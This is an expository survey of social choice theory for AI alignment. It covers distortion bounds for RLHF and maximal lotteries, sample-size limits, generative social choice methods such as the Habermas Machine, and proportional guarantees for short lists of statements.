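In both towns, four of the eight voters prefer a to b, five prefer a to c, and five prefer b to c. A pollster who shows people two alternatives at a time would therefore get identical results in both. But under plurality, a wins in the first town with four first places, and b wins in the second. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, picks the same winners. It eliminates b in the first town and a in the second, and the remaining alternative then beats c by five votes to three.

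Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove that showing people more alternatives does not guarantee finding the plurality winner unless they see all of them. Suppose a pollster knows exactly how the whole population ranks every subset of 999 out of 1,000 alternatives. There are still elections in which the pollster can do no better than guess the plurality winner, with a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The same is true of the winner under single transferable vote.

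The Borda, Kemeny and Copeland rules need only comparisons between pairs of alternatives. Other rules need larger groups, but not all the alternatives at once. With four alternatives, for example, a pollster can show people three at a time and count how often each comes first. A voter's favourite comes first in the three groups that contain it, and the second choice comes first only in the group that leaves out the favourite. The counts therefore match the scores under a rule that awards 3 points for first place and 1 for second. Plurality, which awards points only for first place, cannot be calculated from groups of three.

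Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz also count how many groups of alternatives a pollster has to ask about, assuming that each query reveals the exact views of the whole population. In the worst case, a pollster who asks about pairs must ask about every pair to be certain of the Borda winner. Sampling can still produce an estimate from few answers, because the estimate is allowed to confuse alternatives whose scores are almost equal.

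Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer majority contests than comparing every pair of alternatives. Ariel Procaccia showed in 2008 that it is enough to run a knockout tournament and then match its winner against every alternative it has not yet met. With 1,000 alternatives, this takes at most 1,989 contests instead of 499,500. If the tournament winner loses or ties any of its contests, there is no Condorcet winner.

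### What choices reveal about strength of preference

Knowing every pairwise share exactly still doesn't tell us how much people care. Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose as a result. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any choice could achieve to the average utility the rule actually achieves. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 5 means it may achieve only a fifth of it.

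If people always choose the alternative they prefer, however slight the preference, worst-case distortion grows with the number of alternatives, m. Under the usual ways of scaling utilities, it grows at least in proportion to √m for rules that can choose at random and to m² for rules that cannot.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people sometimes choose the alternative they like less, and do so more often when they like the two almost equally. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Someone who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) chooses x with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The larger s is, the more likely people are to choose the alternative they prefer.

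The bound for maximal lotteries follows from the shape of the curve. It is steepest in the middle, where its slope is ¼, and flattens towards the ends. Writing U(x) for the average utility of x, and ℓ for (σ(s) − ½)/s, Gölz and co-authors show that for any x and y

share who choose x over y − ½ ≤ s × (¼U(x) − ℓU(y)).

By definition, a maximal lottery gets at least half the votes against every alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least 0 when x is the lottery and y is that best alternative. So ¼U(lottery) is at least ℓU(best), and the distortion is at most

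1/(4ℓ) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

The proof for the Borda rule uses the inequality twice and gives the square of this number. RLHF amounts to the Borda rule if the reward model can give each response its own reward and nothing keeps the final model close to the original.

| s | Chance of choosing an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries, at most | Borda rule, at most |
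|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Neither the number of voters nor the number of alternatives appears in these bounds. Noisy choices lead to lower distortion because the size of a majority then partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. When s is large, a slight preference and a strong one produce nearly the same answer.

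No rule can improve on the figures for maximal lotteries if each person makes only one comparison and there are many alternatives. An example with s = 10 shows why. Suppose 4.8 per cent of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2 per cent value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it 52.5 per cent of the time, so every comparison in the population splits evenly. Asking more people therefore cannot reveal that the average utility of a is about 0.048, five times that of any other alternative.

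The guarantee for RLHF fails when training has to keep the model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with s. Take s = 10 again, and suppose that one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Then b does slightly better against c than a does, because b's few supporters almost always choose it over c. If c appears in the comparisons at least 21,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. If the original model almost never produces c, training in effect favors b over a, even though b's average utility is 500 times lower. The higher reward for b would not matter if the model could answer c.

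The bound for Nash learning from human feedback still holds in this setting, because the method compares a and b only with responses that the model is allowed to give.

These bounds assume unlimited comparisons. When comparisons are limited, the number of alternatives matters again. The error term in the guarantee for maximal lotteries becomes small only when the number of comparisons is well above the square of the number of alternatives, even if the developer samples all alternatives equally often. For 1,000 alternative responses, that means well over a million comparisons. Gölz and co-authors also analyse one prompt at a time and do not consider how a model generalises from one prompt to another, so the bounds do not establish how many comparisons a real language model needs.

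### One answer per person or two

Maximizing average utility is only one possible goal. In an example from Halpern and colleagues' survey of social choice and AI alignment, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is also higher for the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

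Egalitarian rules like this depend on how preferences are distributed, which a single comparison per person cannot show. Consider one population in which everyone is indifferent between x and y and answers at random, and another in which half the people strongly prefer x and the other half strongly prefer y. If each person answers one question, the answers split about evenly in both populations, whether a thousand people are asked or a billion.

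Asking each person a second question can show whether people are indifferent or have strong preferences. If everyone compares x and y twice and answers independently each time, indifferent people give the same answer twice only half the time, while people with strong preferences almost always do. In practice, the second question would be about a different pair, and the information would come from which answers tend to occur together. Halpern and colleagues report that both Chidambaram and co-authors and Ge and co-authors studied this for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. The two groups found that one comparison per person is not enough for egalitarian goals. With two comparisons per person, under mild conditions, a researcher can recover the whole distribution of voter types and then optimise any measure of welfare.

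A second answer from the same person helps only if someone records that both answers came from that person and the rule uses that information. Gölz and co-authors prove that their lower bound still holds when each person makes many comparisons, for any rule that gives little probability to an alternative that loses every majority contest. These rules include the Borda rule and maximal lotteries.

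Asking more questions of the same kind may not reveal what a person cares about. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* describes a task with two recipients and two goods, where each question is about who should get one of the goods.

A person may want two recipients to get one good each, without minding who gets which. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that no number of questions about single allocations can reveal this wish, so the researcher has to ask about both allocations together.

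### Minorities, contexts and manipulation

The sampling formula gives the number of people to ask only when the goal is to estimate population-wide shares. A random sample of 13,200 people includes only about 13 members of a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the population. Estimating that group's preferences with the same accuracy requires asking 13,200 of its members, and finding them at random would mean contacting about 13 million people. The number of people who must be asked rises with the number of groups that need separate estimates, and a larger population may well contain more of these groups.

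Preferences that depend on the situation have a similar effect. If ten yes-or-no features of a conversation matter, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is medical, there are 1,024 contexts. If people's preferences in one context don't predict their preferences in the others, and each person answers for only one, the researcher needs 13.5 million people. Twenty features would require 13.8 billion, more than the world's population. But if each feature adds to or subtracts from a response's appeal independently of the others, the researcher has only 20 effects to estimate. The number of people needed depends mostly on how well preferences in one context predict those in another.

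Manipulation is a reason to ask more people than the formula requires. If attackers supply 5 per cent of the answers, they can defeat a response that 52 per cent of honest people prefer, because its share falls to 49.4 per cent. A larger sample helps if the attackers control a fixed number of accounts, but not if their share stays at 5 per cent. A thousand fake accounts make up 7 per cent of the answers when added to 13,200 honest people, but only 0.1 per cent with a million.

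### The "alignment trilemma"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, combine several of these difficulties in what they call the alignment trilemma. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse human values, robust to attacks and changed conditions, and tractable, all at once. For a large population, they put the number of operations needed for the first two at no less than the order of

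κ × 2^d / (ε²nδ),

where d is the number of dimensions of context, n is the size of the population, ε is the permitted error in representing people's values and δ is the permitted chance that the system performs unacceptably. They do not give κ a value, so the figures here set it to 1.

This bound grows exponentially only with the number of context dimensions. With 50 dimensions, a million people, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 10^16 operations. Ten more dimensions multiply that by about 1,000. The population is in the denominator, so if the formula is right, adding people reduces the computation needed for alignment. Raising the population from a million to eight billion lowers the result to about 1.4 × 10^12 operations.

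Sahoo and colleagues give another bound on the number of samples, proportional to the number of people times the number of possible attacks or disturbances. It rises with the population only because it allows for asking everyone about every disturbance. Their definition of representativeness requires the system's estimate of the *average* person's valuation to be within ε of the truth, and a random sample can provide that accuracy. For utilities between 0 and 1, about 50,000 people could evaluate a given system under 100 disturbances to within 0.01, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. That takes five million judgements. For a population of a million, the bound gives 10^12 samples. Choosing the best system would take more judgements than evaluating one.

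Under this definition, a system can also be representative and still fail a minority, as long as its estimate of the average is accurate. Sahoo and colleagues say that current systems learn from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, mostly by people from Western, educated and rich countries, and that global representation would take 10 to 100 million. Estimating the average answer to one question to within one percentage point takes only about 26,500 randomly chosen people, so their estimate of 10 to 100 million makes sense if there are some 400 to 4,000 groups or contexts to estimate separately. The narrow recruitment they describe is a problem, but recruiting more of the same kind of people would not fix it.

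Sahoo and colleagues call their results "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty in particular settings. They suggest, among other remedies, looking for structure that would make the dependence on context polynomial instead of exponential. Anyone who uses a reward model to score a prompt that no annotator has seen already assumes such structure.

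### Agreement among agents

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University derives lower bounds from communication instead of sampling. The model has N agents, both people and AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. (M is unrelated to m, the number of alternatives.) Each objective is a score between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The agents start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to be within ε of each other.

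The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Even so, Nayebi states that in some cases any method of communicating needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The conclusion drawn from this is that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives.

The work is proportional to the number of objectives, so ten objectives take ten times as much work as one. It grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every state of a complicated world needs its own objective.

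The square of N comes from requiring every agent to agree with every other. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the full proof, which adds up the bits over all pairs of agents. But a central collector needs fewer bits in the kind of example the proof uses, where agents must agree about a total of their private numbers. If 1,000 agents each send the collector their number in 17 bits, and the collector sends each of them the total in another 17, they exchange 34,000 bits and agree to well within 0.01. The formula gives 6.6 million bits, apart from a constant factor. The square therefore seems to come from settling each pair's differences separately, which elections and surveys never do. An AI developer also only needs to find out what people want, not to get them to agree with each other.

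The number of states is a more serious obstacle, because thirty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a billion states. For a class of methods in which each bit can change beliefs only gradually and the agents first work out a common starting point, Nayebi's bound rises to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

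Agents with limited computing power may have to learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, D, so that 50 states would require about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, samples. This case has only two agents and one objective, so the number of samples cannot be due to a large population or a long list of values.

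A difference that small barely changes the expected score, so for most purposes the two agents already agree. It matters when the rare state is a catastrophe that the system must handle correctly. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all states evenly.

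## Who proposes the alternatives

When there are too many alternatives to list, the practical solution is to draw up a short list and have people vote on it. The hard part is then writing the list, because even an NP-hard voting rule such as the Kemeny rule is easy to compute for a few alternatives. With 16 alternatives, its dynamic program visits only 65,536 subsets.

### Asking a language model for statements

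Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give this job to a language model. An organiser wants k statements that represent the views of n people on some question, and any possible text may be one of them. The method uses the model to answer two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. With r = 20, it looks for the statement that some 20 members would like best.

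To produce five statements for 100 people, the method first asks for a statement that would suit a group of 20 of them. It predicts everyone's rating of that statement and removes the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, 60, 40 and 20 people, for a total of five generative and 300 discriminative queries. For n people and k statements, the method needs k generative queries, regardless of n, and about n(k + 1)/2 discriminative queries.

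The result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the people, here 20. If any group of 20 or more would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement that high too.

To see why, suppose 20 people would all rate some unwritten statement "excellent". Until the method removes one of them, all 20 are in the pool, so the generative query must return a statement that at least 20 people rate "excellent" or better. The first of these 20 to be removed is among the 20 people who like the returned statement most, and so gets a statement they rate "excellent" or better.

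This argument covers statements that nobody has thought of, but it assumes that the generative query finds the best of all possible texts. Given a list of statements, a program could answer the query by checking each one. Without a list, answering the query requires searching through all the alternatives, which the theorem counts as a single step.

### When the number of people matters

The prompt for a generative query has to describe everyone in the group, and a language model can read only so much text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query can cover at most an eighth of the people, no method can guarantee representation with fewer than

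(2/k) × e^(n/12k)

generative queries. For 10,000 people and five statements, that is about 10^72. The proof relies on artificial cases with an enormous number of statements, each of which appeals to one arbitrary set of people and to nobody else.

If preferences have more structure, random samples of people are enough. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every subset, some statement gets at least a certain rating from exactly the people in that subset. The required sample size is of the order of k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. It does not depend on the size of the population, and it grows at most logarithmically with the number of possible statements, because d is at most log₂ of that number.

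These samples can still be large. Fifty-word statements drawn from a vocabulary of a million words have a VC dimension of at most about 1,000. If the hidden constant were 1, five such statements would require a sample of more than 600,000 people. If opinions varied along only three dimensions and people preferred the statements closest to their own position, the VC dimension would be 4, and about 12,000 people would be enough to keep the chance of failure to one in a million.

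### Two tests of the method

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both kinds of query. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The model was poor at identifying people who might agree with each other, so the researchers grouped participants with a standard clustering program and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster. Of the five final statements, three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The other expressed discomfort with abortion but support for its being legal in cases of special hardship.

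A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78. The more elaborate method added little here, perhaps because the main positions on abortion are familiar.

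A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, allows for mistakes by the language model and limits the total length of the statements. Suppose predicted ratings may be wrong by one level, and a generated statement may be one level worse than intended and have only half the supporters that the best one would. Groups must then be twice as large for the guarantee to cover them, and even their members may be up to three levels worse off. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this three-level loss in the worst case, which is large on their six-level scale.

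They tested a system called PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Average satisfaction was 10 to 40 per cent higher than with four simpler methods. But GPT-4o estimated satisfaction, using a different prompt, and nobody asked the reviewers or participants. Each run covered at most 80 people but required the model to read 9.6 to 25.4 million tokens.

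### The Habermas Machine

Instead of a representative set, the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give the number of drafts at each stage:

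1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. Separate runs of this step produce four winners.
3. The members rank those four, and the same rule picks one.
4. The members criticise it, the machine drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze voting rule because they wanted a rule under which very similar drafts would not split the vote. It compares alternatives through chains of majorities. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest one from y to x. Once the majorities are known, computing the ranking for 16 drafts takes about 16³ = 4,096 steps.

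In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. The difference in size between the two sides of an issue also grew by about eight percentage points, so these groups became less divided. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so the machine did not simply follow the majority.

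These groups were small. For larger ones, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest working in layers, though they say the idea still needs testing. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, whose statements would feed into ten clusters and then a final round. That makes 111 runs of the machine, each with at most ten inputs.

Other successors change different parts of the process. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that builds a statement one token at a time and treats the choice of each token as a collective decision. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and write. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the idea of a representative set of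 viewpoints to simulated people.

### How many drafts are enough?

Chooi and colleagues use a version of the proportional veto core, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. They weight each alternative by how often the generator produces it. With a tolerance of ε, a group containing 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 per cent + ε of the generator's output to it.

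At least a share ε of the output is always safe from every such veto. If ε = 0.1, the probability that 30 random drafts include a safe one is therefore more than 95 per cent. For the 16 drafts of the Habermas Machine, it would be at least 81 per cent.

Identifying a safe draft takes much more work. In Chooi and colleagues' algorithm, randomly chosen voters each strike out the draft they like least until one is left. For ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts and as many voters, regardless of the size of the population. If voters can compare only two drafts at a time, the process takes about 58 million comparisons. Chooi and colleagues also prove that the number of drafts must grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

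The worst case seems far from typical. In simulations with 100 voters and 100 statements, an algorithm of this kind used only 20 of each, and the statements it chose needed an average tolerance of less than 0.002. However, a language model simulated all the voters.

### Five alternatives are always enough, in one sense

Another way to judge a short list is to ask whether a majority would prefer something not on it. A set of alternatives is a Condorcet winning set if no majority of voters prefers the same outside alternative to every member of the set. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, no single alternative qualifies, but the pair A and B does, because only the third voter prefers C to both.

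Some elections need at least three alternatives. The first general upper bound grew with the logarithm of m, and work published in 2020 implied a bound of 32 for any number of voters and alternatives. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) reduced it to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, reduced it to five. They prove that for any k and any β between 0 and 1, there is a set of k alternatives such that no outside alternative is preferred to all of them by more than a share

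β + (1 − β)^k

of the voters. For k = 5, the best choice of β is about 0.33, which gives 46.5 per cent. For k = 4, the lowest possible value is 52.8 per cent, so the formula does not show that four are enough. With ten alternatives, the share falls to about 30 per cent.

This guarantee applies to the list, not to the alternative that wins. If the three voters choose between A and B, A wins by two votes to one, but two of the three prefer C to A. The list still meets the guarantee because each voter may compare C with a different member. It may need to be much longer if voters must all compare a given outsider with the same member. Song and colleagues cite a bound of 3,927 alternatives for a list in which, for every outsider, at least 49 per cent of voters prefer one particular member to it, but no fixed number is enough if the threshold is 50 per cent.

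The theorem also proves only that a suitable set exists. Song and colleagues derive it from the equilibrium of an imaginary market, where voters with random incomes face personal prices for the alternatives. With an ordinary list, a program can try every set of five in polynomial time, though 1,000 alternatives have about 8 trillion such sets. Some five of the 10^470 possible texts must form a Condorcet winning set, but nobody can find them by trying every set. Even checking five proposed texts would mean ruling out every other text as a rival.

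### Choosing the best committee

Many rules for electing a committee select the best set of a given size k, which adds a third parameter to n and m. The Chamberlin-Courant rule for approval ballots chooses k alternatives so that as many voters as possible approve of at least one. Finding such a committee is NP-hard. If each voter approves of exactly two alternatives, we can draw the alternatives as points and the voters as links between them. The rule then chooses k points that touch as many links as possible.

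Yang and Wang (2021), in *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination*, bring together results for this rule and two others, proportional approval voting and minimax approval voting. For all three:

- With few alternatives, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, because a program can try all 2^m sets.
- With few voters, it is also fixed-parameter tractable, because alternatives that have the same supporters are interchangeable.
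- With a small committee, it is W[1]-hard or harder. With 1,000 alternatives, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 committees of ten.

In this respect, committee elections are like the Young rule and unlike the Kemeny rule.

Fish and colleagues avoid this difficulty by settling for a set that may not be the best. Their method chooses one statement at a time and only has to ensure that no large enough group falls below a common rating. A stronger condition would rule out any group whose members all prefer some other statement to their own, whatever the ratings. Boehmer and colleagues note that a set meeting this condition may not exist, and that deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

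### Power over the list

Whoever writes the list can decide much of the outcome before anyone votes. Suppose that 100 people vote on whether their country should stay in a union, leave it or negotiate a looser membership:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Stay | Looser | Leave |
| 35 | Leave | Looser | Stay |
| 20 | Looser | Leave | Stay |

If the ballot offers only "stay" and "leave", "leave" wins by 55 votes to 45. If it also offers looser membership, that option beats "leave" by 65 to 35 and "stay" by 55 to 45. Fish and colleagues similarly note that an intermediate option might have had more support in the 2016 Brexit referendum but was not on the ballot.

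The list-maker has even more power when there is a majority cycle. If three equal groups of voters rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, then A wins if the list is A and B, B wins if it is B and C, and C wins if it is A and C.

Computational hardness offers little protection against manipulation by whoever proposes the alternatives. Choosing which alternatives to add or delete is NP-hard under the Borda rule, but someone with 16 drafts and a good model of the voters can try all 65,536 possible lists.

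A language model can have this power without anyone intending it. Chooi and colleagues imagine a generator that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule elects the insult. The proportional veto core lets any group of more than 1 per cent of voters block it, if ε is negligible. But that protection also depends on what the generator writes. If half of its statements were insults, blocking them would take more than half of the voters.

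### Letting participants write the list

One reply is to let everyone propose alternatives. On the platforms Polis and Remesh, participants submit short statements and rate those of others, so the organiser no longer controls what people can propose. But *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that each participant rates only a small fraction of the statements. If 10,000 participants each submit one, nobody will read them all, and the platform gains influence by choosing which ones to show. Open submission also can't find a compromise that nobody has submitted.

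Fish and colleagues suggest combining open submission with a language model. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated ones. The organiser would accept the generated set only if none of the participants' statements revealed a group that it had failed to represent. This check protects people even if the model is biased or someone has manipulated it, but only against omissions that a participant has put into words. A complete check takes about 10,000 ratings for 100 participants and 100 million for 10,000 participants, so the organiser of the larger process would have to rely on samples.

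### Guarantees and tests

A missing compromise would violate a guarantee that covers all possible statements. Such a guarantee therefore addresses the objection, but in practice it holds only as far as the language model can find that compromise. Boehmer and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow, but nobody can measure all of those errors without knowing the best possible statement. Chooi and colleagues' guarantee is much easier to put into practice because it requires only random samples from the generator, but we can infer little from it about statements that the generator hardly ever produces.

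The remaining option is to test the generator. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the original Habermas Machine did nothing to make its drafts diverse or representative, apart from avoiding exact repeats. In the 2024 study, however, the researchers did check the results for bias. In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 participants, they found no significant link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups changed their minds.

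A test by Chooi and colleagues had a worse result. They simulated an electorate of only conservatives and asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement on abortion. When the model knew only the topic, its statements needed an average tolerance of 0.28 to escape a veto. They did worse than statements picked at random from the simulated voters, which needed 0.18. When the model was also given descriptions of 20 of the voters, the figure fell to 0.11. The veto algorithm chose among 20 of the voters' own statements, and its choices needed about 0.001.
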